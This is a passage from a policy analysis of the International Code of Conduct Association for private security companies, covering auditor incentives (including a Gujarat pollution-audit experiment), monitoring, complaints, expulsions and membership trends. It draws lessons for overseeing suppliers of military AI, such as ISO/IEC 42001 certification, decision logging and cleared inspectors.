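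Neither study compared the conduct of certified and uncertified companies, so the effect of certification remains unknown. One finding in its favour comes from earlier research by MacLeod, in which companies without a certificate were much less aware of the risks they posed to outsiders, and half of those that responded did not mention local communities at all. But this may be because the more conscientious companies were the first to seek certificates.

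### Who pays the auditor

An auditor might not know enough to fail a company that has no grievance procedure. Nobody had used management standards to regulate human rights before PSC.1, and MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt think that certification bodies and the accreditors that oversee them still knew too little about the subject. Training could give them that knowledge.

The auditor's financial dependence on the company is a harder problem. The company picks its auditor, pays the fee and can switch auditors next time. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt describe certification bodies as working in a niche market with diminishing returns and under pressure to keep their clients. They add that companies may come to treat a certificate as guaranteed. A strict auditor risks losing the client, and the people who benefit from strict audits, such as those living near a checkpoint, don't hire the auditors.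 In private security, the effect of these incentives is inferred from who pays whom, but economists have measured it for pollution audits in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. The rules contained more safeguards than most. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Yet according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant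 would have cost around $800, and some auditors had evidently stopped taking measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
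- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The least accurate quarter got about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

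Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system to check its auditors' reports. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed about 29 percent of readings.

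Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as passing. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant did not pay them, so the change was not due to better auditors. Some false reporting still occurred.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That gap partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

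Gujarat later adopted part of the design. Software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to.

The study can't show which of the four changes was responsible for the results, since the plants got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone rechecks their readings.

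Private security certification has the same feature that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. The safeguards in Gujarat failed to prevent this, and private security has fewer of them. UKAS watches some audits, but it does not send a second team to repeat them. This doesn't prove that security auditors falsify data. The website studies show only that they missed or tolerated failings.

Part of the Gujarat design would carry over well. The Association could assign auditors and pay them from a pool that companies fund, as a condition of its certificate. A second team could recheck vetting files and weapons training records, or send a test complaint through the grievance procedure to see whether anyone answers. But it couldn't recheck how guards behaved at a roadblock last March. The next inspector can measure the same emissions from a chimney, but guards who know an inspector has arrived will be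 on their best behaviour.

Gujarat also had a regulator that acted when it learned of violations. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits changed what plants did because a bad report could shut them down, and a voluntary code needs some substitute for that threat.

### The AI standard

A certificate of the same type already exists for AI companies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. A company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, as Bologa explains in an article for the think tank CEPA. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

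Bologa lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. At least four of the eight companies that the War Department admitted to its classified networks in May 2026 therefore have a certificate for some of their work. Specialist military suppliers have begun to obtain certificates too. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) announced a certificate for a British AI company that serves the defence sector.

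AI suppliers, like security companies, hire accredited auditors to certify them. In January 2026, UKAS accredited BSI, the British standards body, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI certified Accelleo in May. Anthropic's certificate came from Schellman, a private firm accredited by an American body. But AI suppliers have no counterpart to the Association that would compare the standard with a code and ask about whatever the standard omits.

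Certificates also vary in scope. *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance*, a post by Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, reports that Amazon's 2024 certificate covered four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The post adds that OpenAI describes its certified system as covering consumer and business products, but it is unclear whether that includes a model on a classified military network. IBM's certificate covers only its Granite language models. An army that asks a supplier for its certificate may get one that doesn't cover the product it is buying.

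Suppliers describe their certificates generously. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the certificate independent validation of a comprehensive framework for managing risk, and listed rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended among the framework's elements. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a testing procedure and follows it, which is useful to know because a company that keeps no record of its failures is unlikely to learn from them. But following the procedure does not guarantee that the systems behave as intended, and Bologa states that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers or rule out misuse.

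The difference between checking a company's procedures and checking its product's performance matters most in a weapon system. For software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage, an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 could ask who at the supplier is responsible for the risk that the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The auditor could also ask whether the company assessed that risk, how it monitors errors and what it does when someone reports one. A company with good answers would pass. But a standard for procedures sets no maximum error rate, so two suppliers could both hold the certificate even if one's software mistook buses ten times as often as the other's.

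MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt cite earlier research that found companies had managed to shift the focus of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, from environmental targets to management processes.

The error rate also depends heavily on factors outside the developer's organisation. A contractor may have combined the model with other software, and the army chooses the cameras, decides how confident the software must be before it flags a vehicle, and sets how long an officer has to check the result. A model that did well on clear daytime images at the developer's office may do badly on images taken through smoke. An auditor who examines only the developer's management system would not see any of these factors.

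In one respect, though, the Gujarat design suits AI better than it suits guarding, because a second team can repeat the measurements. It can run the same model on the same ten thousand images and compare its error count with the first auditor's, much as the engineering colleges remeasured the same chimneys. Someone other than the supplier could choose and pay both teams. For a weapon system, however, the testers would need the version the army uses, with the army's own sensors and settings, and only the army can provide that.

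## Monitoring and complaints

An auditor sees a security company for a few days a year. The Association is responsible for finding out what the company's guards do the rest of the time, and relies on companies' own reports, the news, site visits and civil society groups. If all of these miss something, the people harmed can complain.

### How the Association watches companies

Every company must file a self-assessment each year. The secretariat, the Association's staff in Geneva, reads the answers and usually sends back four to eight points to improve. ICoCA's *2020 Company Self-Assessment* (2021) reports that 94 of 105 companies filed in 2020 and that the Association expelled seven that did not. ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022) reports that four of 98 failed to file the following year, and that all four had already said they were leaving.

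Companies admit failings in these reports. In 2021, one in five had no process for identifying how its work might harm people's rights. Some of the others misunderstood the exercise and instead assessed how human rights problems might harm the company. Many that used subcontractors did not apply their vetting rules to the subcontractors' guards.

The argument for keeping the answers secret is that companies are then more candid. ICoCA's *Procédures relatives aux rapports, au suivi et à l'évaluation de la performance* (2020) bars the secretariat from showing the non-public parts to other members or outsiders unless the company agrees. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether a company that admitted a gap one year had closed it by the next.

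Self-assessments are least reliable on incidents. Many companies reported none for the previous year, and ICoCA thought the most likely reason was that their reporting systems did not work. It still judged the self-assessments broadly accurate. Both judgements can be right, because a company can truthfully say it received no reports if nobody knows where to send them.

News and civil society groups give the Association information that doesn't pass through the company. ICoCA's *Monitoring* describes round-the-clock tracking of news in several languages and a network of more than forty organisations that act as its "eyes and ears". But the Association's civil society members come from 25 countries and its companies work in 106 territories, so it has no local civil society member in most of the places where they work.

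The executive director can order a site visit at a member's request or when the available information suggests a problem. A committee drawn equally from companies, governments and civil society reviews the programme of visits. The company needs its client's consent for a visit, since the client usually controls the site. If the client refuses, the executive director can ask for a meeting to explain the visit and offer changes to it. After that, the Association has no recourse, because a company that sought consent in good faith is not held responsible for its client's refusal. This is fair to the company, but it lets the client veto the visit.

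When the secretariat suspects a breach, it first asks the company for an explanation and discusses the problem in confidence. The executive director refers alleged violations to the board, which can set a deadline for corrective action and must begin suspension proceedings if the company does not act. The board may also publish a statement about the company, after weighing how publicity would affect the company and the industry.

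### From complaint to outcome

ICoCA and DCAF's *Collecting, Documenting & Reporting on Private Security* (2021), a guide for civil society groups, gives the example of a guard who fired at alleged thieves. A stray bullet paralysed a three-year-old boy, and his parents complained to the company but got no reply. What could they get from ICoCA in Geneva?

ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* invites complaints from anyone who has been harmed, or who has reason to believe that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The Articles are narrower, requiring specific allegations that would amount to a breach of the Code, and harm to the person complaining or to someone that person represents. A journalist who saw guards beat a stranger could therefore complain under the website's criteria but would not meet those in the Articles.

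ICoCA's complaints procedure, *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020), requires complainants to name the company, describe what it did, give the place and date, and declare that their account is true. Those who fear reprisals can withhold their names and complain through a representative. The secretariat returns incomplete complaints with a note on what is missing, and complainants can file them again.

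When a complaint involves a possible crime, such as a shooting, the secretariat identifies the authority that could prosecute and suspends its own work until the board decides whether to refer the case. This avoids interfering with an investigation, but in a country where the police don't investigate, it still delays the most serious complaints.

After this, the secretariat looks mainly at whether the company's own grievance procedure can handle the complaint, and much less at whether the guard was wrong to fire. If the procedure seems adequate, the secretariat has 30 days to tell the parents about it and about alternatives such as the client's procedure, mediation or the courts. If the parents say the company never answered, the secretariat reviews the procedure and the board can recommend changes. If the board agrees that the procedure is deficient, the parents should hear within 60 days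 of filing that they can get the Association's informal help in reaching a settlement (its "good offices"), an outside mediator or information about other routes. The Association can extend both deadlines.

ICoCA cannot order the company to pay for the boy's care. Its Articles rule out imposing "a specific award", and its secretariat must stay neutral, so it can't advise or represent the parents. ICoCA can require the company to cooperate and to have a working grievance procedure, and can suspend or expel it if it doesn't. The board may treat a complaint as addressed once the parties have taken it to another fair procedure, so a complaint may be closed before the parents have received anything.

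Everyone involved in a complaint promises in writing to keep the process confidential. Unless the board decides otherwise, the secretariat keeps a public register with the date of each complaint, the company's name, the alleged violation and how the process ended. ICoCA's published yearly summaries contain no names or outcomes, so they don't show whether any complainant has ever received a remedy.

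### The record

The first summary, from ICoCA (2023), covers 2022, and summaries in the same form follow for ICoCA's 2023, 2024 and 2025 figures.

| Year | Complaints that year | Total since the start | Of the total, alleging a breach of the Code | Of the total, against member companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 43 | 4 | 12 |
| 2023 | 2 | 45 | 5 | 14 |
| 2024 | 5 | 48 | 10 | 18 |
| 2025 | 14 (9 in the annual report) | 57 | 19 | 23 |

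The complaints page calls the ten cases in the 2024 total "Code Violations", but they are accusations rather than findings. The summary for the same year describes them as complaints "alleging" a violation, and the complaints procedure seldom decides who was right. The 2022 total includes four such accusations, all received that year, so on these figures none of the 38 complaints from earlier years alleged a breach of the Code. At least some of those earlier complaints were labour disputes over contracts and unpaid wages.

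ICoCA has published two sets of figures for 2025 that do not match. Its annual report, for the twelve months to October 2025, gives nine complaints, seven active compliance concerns (suspected breaches that the secretariat is pursuing) and no expulsions. The separate summary for 2025 gives fourteen complaints, thirteen concerns and one termination. The correct number of complaints is probably nine, because the running total rose by nine, and adding the five from 2024 gives fourteen.

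There is no usable count for 2026. *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026* (2026) linked to a "2026 summary" in the spring, but every figure ICoCA publishes under 2026 is identical to the one for 2025.

Nine complaints a year is very few for 177 companies. In late 2025, 85 of them held the Association's certificate, and the rest were working towards it or had joined as affiliates, which accept oversight without being full members. The Association's 2025 budget of 1,893,540 Swiss francs, about 10,700 per company, has to pay for certification, monitoring, complaints, research, conferences and rent.

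The Association's 2024 accounts show how little it can spend on inspection. It had no more than ten full-time staff and spent 77,447 francs on all travel, including travel to conferences. ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) counted 157 companies at the time, so travel spending was under 500 francs per company. Total spending exceeded income by about 265,000 francs, and the reserve fell by more than half. Companies' dues and joining fees supplied 39 percent of revenue. Like an auditor, the Association therefore depends on money from those it checks, but the problem is milder because governments pay most of the rest and no single company can take its fee to a rival association.

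### The North Mara review

The Association has published more about its review at North Mara, the Canadian company Barrick's gold mine in northern Tanzania, than about any other review. The guards work for SGA Tanzania, part of SGA Security Group, a certified member. In April 2024 UN experts from six mandates, including the rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, wrote about the mine. They had received allegations of killings, assault, torture and sexual abuse by security forces and private contractors, including 12 deaths linked to the forces assigned to the mine. Barrick replied that the allegations were "misdirected, unfounded", according to Engineering News' *Allegations of human rights abuses 'unfounded', Barrick Gold tells UNHRC*.

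Two months later Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) linked the police who guard the mine to the killing of at least six people since February. The police had accused the dead and injured of invading the site to dig for gold.

The Association's staff arrived in December, eight months after the UN letter, and stayed for three days. Barrick, an observer in the Association, hosted them. ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025) lists the people they consulted: guards, mine managers, police, civil society groups and community representatives. They also attended a community meeting and drove through nearby villages. The published accounts do not mention interviews with the injured or the families of the dead.

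ICoCA (2024) explains in its public summary that the specific allegations against SGA were unclear and that its remit covered only private security. Its staff met the regional police commander but did not investigate the police. They found no evidence that SGA was breaking the Code, and no credible evidence implicating it in abuses. SGA's guards at the mine carry no weapons, not even batons, and have orders to disengage from confrontations. When intruders refuse to leave or threaten violence, the guards call the police, who take over.

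ICoCA also thought that Barrick's work with the community appeared to be improving relations, and it expected security incidents to keep falling. It sent a detailed report and recommendations to SGA and Barrick. The public got a two-page summary, which ICoCA announced in September 2025, nine months after the visit. ICoCA has agreed to return.

The finding about SGA is believable, since its guards were unarmed and the killings that Human Rights Watch described involved the police. But the review ended at the point where the guards hand an intruder over, and the worst of the alleged violence comes after that. Paragraph 25 of the Code requires a company to take reasonable steps to keep its services from contributing to abuses. Judging whether a company does so when it calls in a police force accused of killing intruders would require examining the police. The public summary discusses paragraph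 20 at length but never mentions paragraph 25.

Critics of the mine have spent much longer there. MiningWatch Canada (2025) reports nine field assessments since 2014 and says the mine's grievance procedure failed to deal fairly with the harm. Coumans (2024), who coordinates the group's research, describes a long history of reported violence against the local Kuria people by private mine security and police. The British group RAID argues that the police work for the mine under a signed agreement and that this arrangement is therefore central to the violence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *21 Indigenous Kurya community members file lawsuit in Canada against Barrick Gold*. ICoCA saw a clear separation between the two chains of command. Its account is compatible with RAID's, since police can take orders only from their own officers and still be there because the mine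 wants them.

The courts have not settled the facts. Twenty-one Tanzanians sued Barrick in Canada in 2022, but an Ontario court dismissed the claims two weeks before the Association's visit, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ontario court dismisses human rights claims against Barrick* (2024). The judge ruled that the case belonged in Tanzania. The Deep Dive's *Tensions Mount at Barrick Gold Subsidiary in Tanzania* reports that two earlier cases in Britain were settled without any admission of liability. Barrick cites Tanzania's human rights commission, which found no violations connected with security at the mine.

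### Good conduct or poor access

A low complaint count could mean that the guards behave well. This is plausible because 82 percent of the guards at the Association's companies were unarmed in 2021, and companies that volunteer for oversight are probably better than average to begin with.

It could also mean that people who have been harmed do not reach the Association in Geneva. Its secretariat speaks English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, but not Arabic, although more of its companies operate in Iraq than anywhere else. It may ask a member group to help with other languages. MacLeod's website studies showed that many of the companies' own complaints procedures were hard to find or use. A complainant must also be able to name the company. ICoCA and DCAF warn that people struggle to tell police from private guards, because the two often work in mixed teams and some officers take guard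 shifts in their free time. In 2025 the Association turned away nine further complaints because they concerned organisations that were not security companies, as many as it received about companies that were.

The North Mara case also supports poor access as an explanation. Allegations there had reached the UN, three advocacy groups and courts in two countries. In explaining why it went there, the Association cites the UN letter but no complaint made to the Association itself. People with a grievance went where they might get compensation or publicity, and the Association offers little of either.

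On the present evidence, poor access explains more of the low count than good conduct does. Nobody has measured either, though it would not be very hard. Researchers could survey people who live near guarded sites and ask whether guards had harmed them, whether they had complained, and whether they had heard of the Association. The Association could also pick half of its companies' sites at random and advertise the complaints procedure there in local languages, by radio and through local groups. Complaints should stay rare at those sites if the guards are behaving well. A sharp rise would show that the lack of complaints at other sites is little evidence of good conduct. The Association could also compare each company's reports of shots fired and people injured with the complaints from the same places, since a site with many injuries and no complaints probably has an access problem. Outsiders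 can't make this comparison because the self-assessments are confidential.

In 2025, the Association and its partners began using European Union funding to train local groups in six countries to document abuses and take cases to court. If the training works, the number of complaints should rise. That rise would reflect better access to the complaints process, even if it appeared to show worse conduct by guards.

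### What inspectors and developers cannot see

If the same system applied to AI suppliers, a developer's self-assessment would have the "zero incidents" problem in an extreme form. The developer could truthfully report no incidents even if its model had contributed to dozens of mistaken strikes, because the army has no reason to tell it about them. News reports would cover the strikes but not the software. A civil society group could count the dead and photograph the crater without learning which program had put the building on a target list.

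A visit would need the army's consent, and under the Association's current rules the army could refuse without any consequence for the supplier. Even with consent, a review modeled on North Mara would examine the company but not the public force it serves, which for military AI would leave out everyone who uses the product in combat.

Three separate things hide the use of a model. People tend to call all of them secrecy, but they need different remedies.

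Classification is a legal barrier to monitoring. The records exist, but only people with a security clearance and a reason to see them may read them. This excludes an inspector from Geneva and most of the developer's own staff. An engineer with a clearance who sees a model misused on a military network may not be allowed to report it to the colleague responsible for the company's usage policy.

A classified network's isolation from the public internet is a technical barrier to monitoring, because the developer cannot record requests as it does on its own servers. Even if the army has nothing to hide, the soldiers' questions and the model's answers stay inside the network, and automatic alerts cannot reach the developer's safety team.

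The last possibility is that no record exists. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it produced, who saw the result and what that person did next. If the software does not save this information, or deletes it after a month, even an investigator with security clearance cannot recover it. The army itself could not find out whether the model had misread an image or an officer had ignored a correct warning.

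Armies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who learned which images fool a targeting model could hide from it, and a log of what the model received would expose the sensors and informants behind the data. Armies also have their own lawyers and investigators, who may do this monitoring well. But if an army reports the results to nobody, an outside body cannot tell whether the supplier kept to a code.

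### The person who was harmed

Someone whose house collapses in an air strike cannot see which companies, if any, were involved, whereas the people in Nisour Square could see the men who were shooting at them. She knows the place and the date, and perhaps a fragment of metal identifies the weapon. One company's model might have spotted vehicles in drone footage, another's might have summarised intercepted calls, and a third company's platform might have combined the two for an officer who trusted the result or overruled it. Any of these systems or the officer could have made the mistake, and the army may have used no AI that day.

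The Association's procedure requires a complaint to name the company and describe what it did wrong. She can do neither, so the secretariat would have to return her complaint as incomplete. A complaints body for military AI would need to accept complaints that give only a place and a date, then investigate whether any member's product was involved, which would require access to the army's records.

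The number of strikes makes monitoring even harder. Maven reportedly supported 13,000 strikes during the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. An inspector who reviewed ten a day would need three and a half years to get through them. Outside inspectors would therefore have to rely on samples and on complaints about particular cases.

### What could be recovered

Logging has to come first, because inspectors need records to examine. It is also the duty best suited to a code for suppliers, since they design the software. A code could require every product sold for targeting or intelligence to record the model version, the input, the output and the user's response, and to keep the record for some years. The software can also make tampering detectable by including in each entry a hash, a short string computed from the previous entry. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer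 match. Someone outside the military unit using the product needs to hold a copy of the latest hash, or the unit could change an entry and recompute all the hashes that follow.

Logs would not capture an officer reading a result off the screen and passing it on by telephone. An army could also switch the logging off, or buy from a supplier that left it out. But armies have their own reason to want logs, since they need to know why a strike hit the wrong building, so logging may be the easiest of the duties to persuade them to accept.

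Cleared inspectors could then read the logs where they are kept. A small panel might check a random sample of cases each quarter against the supplier's commitments and publish only the totals and the kinds of failure. Given the place and date of an incident, it could also search the records and tell the complainant whether a member's product was involved. Staffing the panel would be difficult because governments grant clearances, usually to their own citizens, and can withdraw them. The Association's board includes civil society groups from countries where its companies work, but a panel for an American network would probably consist of Americans approved by their government. The government would still decide what they could publish. The complaints procedure would not work if the panel told every complainant that it could neither confirm nor deny a product's involvement.

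Staff can report some things that logs and inspectors can't detect. The Code already requires companies to protect employees who report wrongdoing in good faith. For classified work, that promise offers little protection on its own, because an engineer who describes a secret operation to an association in Geneva may be committing a crime, and the employer can't waive the law. A recipient with security clearance, such as the inspectors' panel, would solve part of this problem if the law allowed staff to report to it directly.

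Much of what a developer's employees know is not classified, however. They know whether managers overrode a bad test result, removed a safeguard at a customer's request, or sold a model for a purpose that its own testers had warned against. They could report these things to an outside body without describing any military operation, though confidentiality agreements might still deter them unless the code required companies to waive them for such reports. Such reporting is the only one of the three measures that a group of suppliers could adopt without asking an army first. It covers what happens inside the company before delivery, but it would not help someone whose house was destroyed find out whose software was involved.

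## What a company loses by breaking or leaving a code

If an inspector or an employee shows that a company has broken the code, the heaviest penalty the Association can impose is expulsion, since it can't fine anyone or award damages. Expulsion hurts a company only as much as membership was worth to it, and a company that expects to be expelled can resign first.

### How the Association can expel a company

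Under ICoCA's Articles, the board can suspend or expel a company that misses a deadline for correcting a breach or fails to cooperate in good faith. A company whose guards beat someone can therefore stay a member if it retrains them and fixes its grievance procedure by the deadline.

Board decisions normally need eight of the twelve directors, including at least two each from industry, governments and campaigners. Three of the four industry directors can therefore block a penalty by voting against it or staying away. Governments have needed only two directors to block a decision, because one of their four seats was vacant at the end of every reporting year from 2021 to 2025. Companies might never have joined without this rule, because governments and campaigners could have outvoted them, but the rule also lets the industry protect its own members.

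### Who has been expelled, and why

When *Certifying Private Security Companies* was published in 2019, the Association had not suspended any company for breaching the Code. It has since expelled companies, but mostly for paperwork failures, as far as the published grounds show.

ICoCA expelled seven companies in 2020 for not filing self-assessments. Its *2020-2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists five more expulsions, three for the same reason and two for "cooperation in bad faith". The three companies that had not filed were already leaving, so they had little to lose from expulsion.

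The next year's figures are inconsistent. A table in ICoCA's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022) shows five terminations, one for bad faith and none for failing to file, which leaves four unexplained. According to the text above the table, three companies were expelled for not filing, but the same sentence appears in the previous year's report and may have been left in by mistake. ICoCA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) records no terminations. ICoCA's *Membership Update April-June Q2 2024* (2024) reports that five companies lost their membership that quarter, but gives neither their names nor the grounds.

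No published ground for any expulsion mentions force, detention or any other treatment of the public, though "bad faith" could cover something serious, such as obstructing an inquiry into a shooting. The Association also had few cases that might have led to an expulsion on such grounds. By October 2023 it had opened 16 compliance concerns in its history, three of them about staff misconduct, and had closed them all.

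The membership figures suggest that most companies that leave are not expelled. In the table below, the number of departures is the previous year's total plus the number of companies that joined, minus the new total.

| Year to 31 October | Companies at year end | Certified | Joined | Implied departures | Reported terminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 108 | 52 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| 2023 | 127 | 58 | 29 | 10 | 0 |
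| 2024 | 157 | 67 | 30 | 0 | 5 (April to June only) |
| 2025 | 177 | 85 | 34 | 14 | 0 |

The 2024 row can't be right, because it implies that no companies left, yet five were expelled that spring. The four-year totals are probably more reliable. Over that period, 111 companies joined and the total rose by 76 from 101 in 2021, so about 35 left. The Association reported expelling ten. The other 25 or so may have closed, merged, stopped paying or decided that membership wasn't worth the trouble. ICoCA's *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) mention affiliates that "exited the membership" but give no further details.

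Expulsions may be rare because the threat of expulsion works, and a company that fixes its vetting under pressure is a better result than one that leaves and escapes oversight. According to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the secretariat told the board in April 2026 that it seldom finds significant problems when companies renew their certificates because it monitors them throughout. But a body that never looked hard would also find few problems and expel few companies. To tell effective monitoring from lax monitoring, outsiders would need to know how often the board had demanded corrections and how many companies made them before the deadline. The yearly summaries don't include either number.

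### A deadline that moved

The Association has one penalty that requires no finding of misconduct. Companies that join without a certificate lose their membership if they don't get one by a set date.

This date has moved repeatedly. The original Articles gave uncertified companies members' rights until a date that the General Assembly was to choose in September 2016. That date became 30 September 2018. ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020) describes a 2017 amendment that gave these companies two years from April 2018. Members later voted to move the first deadline from April to December 2020, as ICoCA reported, and to give other companies until the end of their third calendar year.

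The deadline seems to have had an effect when it finally arrived. Twenty-three companies obtained the Association's certificate for the first time in the year to October 2021, more than in any earlier year. This is the best evidence that the threat of losing membership can make companies commit money and staff time, both of which an outside audit requires. But the Association also made certificates easier to get in the same period by accepting more certification bodies, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

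Since January 2020, companies that dislike the deadline have also been able to join as affiliates, who have no vote and no date by which they must be certified. Some stay affiliates because they can't meet the ISO standard, and others because their customers don't ask for more.

### The most a company can lose

A company that loses its membership loses its vote, its place in the Association's register and the Association's certificate. It keeps its state licence, its weapons, its staff and its PSC.1 or ISO 18788 certificate. It may lose contracts if a government or another client insists on membership. It may also become slightly less attractive to clients who buy insurance, because one insurance programme for hostile environments offered lower premiums to clients who hired the Association's companies.

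Because a company can resign, the most the Association can take away is the value of membership. For example, if membership brings a company 300,000 francs a year in extra profit and costs it 50,000 in audits, dues and staff time, the company loses 250,000 francs a year by leaving. If it is offered work that the Code forbids and that would earn it 400,000 a year, it does better to resign and accept. Stricter inspections would not change that, and would only make the company resign sooner instead of cheating for a while as a member.

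Actual dues are small. The 157 companies paid about 650,000 francs in annual fees in 2024, an average of roughly 4,100 each, so few are likely to leave just to save the fee. The audit costs more. But the first number in the example matters most, and it may be close to zero for a company whose customers have never heard of the Association.

Publicity could add to the penalty, because a company that leaves in disgrace may lose customers who never required membership, but only if those customers know about the disgrace. Clients couldn't tell from the quarterly notice that five companies had left whether a company had obstructed an investigation or forgotten to submit a form.

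### Decline or growth

By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the Code. At that stage a company could sign without facing audits, inspections or questions from a complaints body. Around 2018, once membership brought oversight, the Association had only 92 member companies. It had 177, including affiliates, by November 2025 and 189 by April 2026.

Lubin, in *AI Broke the Code*, writes of a "significant decline" in participating states and companies, without giving figures, while the Association describes steady growth. For companies, both are right, depending on the starting year. The number of companies has fallen by about three-quarters since 2013 but has roughly doubled since 2018.

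More than six hundred companies that had signed the rules by 2013 were not members five years later. Some had probably closed or merged, so they should not all be counted as refusals. Many signatures on a new AI code would show little until the signatories faced an audit.

The later growth is real but less impressive than it looks, because most of it came from affiliates, a category that did not exist in 2018 and made up 70 of the 177 companies in November 2025. The number of full members rose only from 92 to 107. The Association's strongest point is that the number of companies holding its certificate, the most demanding level of membership, rose from 16 in 2018 to 85 in 2025.

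Lubin's claim is harder to support for states. ICoCA had three member governments in 2017, seven in 2021 and ten in April 2026, after Belize and Panama joined. Government funding has declined, however. The United States gave about 353,000 francs in 2022, 201,000 in 2023 and 108,000 in 2024, and is not among the governments ICoCA thanks for funding in 2025. Sweden gave about 91,000 in 2022 and nothing in the next two years. These declines leave ICoCA more dependent on company dues.

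### Careful companies join

A growing membership with a good safety record would not show that the Code had changed anyone's behaviour. Careful companies can join easily because they already do most of what the Code requires, while reckless ones would have to change a great deal. Because of this self-selection, members differ from other companies before the Code has had any effect.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 companies of equal size, 40 are careful and cause one serious incident each a year, while 60 are reckless and cause five each, for a total of 340. Thirty of the careful companies then join a new code, and no company changes how it operates.

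The members average one incident each. The ten careful companies and 60 reckless ones outside the code have 310 incidents among them, or about 4.4 each. The total is still 340 incidents, so the people living near the guards are no safer than before, but a client comparing the two groups would conclude that the code cuts incidents by more than three-quarters.

Selection can also work the other way. A company with a bad reputation might join to repair it, so members could look worse than outsiders even if the code was improving their conduct. Either way, comparing members with non-members gives only weak evidence of the code's effect. A better study would follow the same companies from before they joined until some years afterwards, ideally companies that joined because a client forced them to.

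The Association has some evidence of this sort. It checks every self-assessment against about 550 indicators, so it can compare a company's results from one year to the next. In 2023 it reported that companies' policies had improved in aggregate between 2021 and 2022, and that several companies had introduced missing policies on matters such as incident reporting and sexual exploitation after talking to the secretariat. An aggregate can improve because weak companies leave and strong ones join, but turnover less easily explains the new policies that followed these conversations. They suggest that membership changes some companies, at least on paper. However, writing a policy takes little effort, and none of this shows that a company turned down work.

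The most obvious groups outside the Code are those that fight for money, like Russia's Wagner Group, and the Association doesn't want them to join. It has asked governments to distinguish legitimate security providers from groups that take part in hostilities, because it thinks blurring the two makes war crimes more likely. That position is sensible, but it means the Code deliberately excludes the private forces most likely to commit atrocities.

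Small and informal companies are another large group. People the Association consulted in Somalia in 2022 thought more than a thousand formal and informal security outfits had operated there at some point. Only a small fraction could bid for big international contracts, and most of those were members. That year, Kenyan trade associations had more than two thousand member companies between them, while the Association had 108 worldwide. In mid-2025 the Association had still not fully entered the South African market.

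Most of these companies have no customer who cares about the code. Directors complained in June 2025 about clients who look only for the lowest price. Some companies outside the Association also work as subcontractors for its members. Most of the subcontractors that members reported using in 2021 had no past or present link to the Association.

### AI companies' own promises

AI companies have made their own promises about military use and dangerous models. These work like codes that a company can leave without penalty, since each company judges its own compliance and no outside body can expel it. Three of these promises have lasted long enough to show what happens when a company has a lot to lose by keeping them.

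Google made its promise after its staff protested against Project Maven, under which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Today's Maven system grew from that programme. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

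That October Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The second reason weakens the case as evidence that the principles constrained Google, and Google might have lost the bid anyway. Still, it gave up the chance of a very large sale and cited its own rules as one reason, which is closer to constraint than anything in the Association's published record of penalties.

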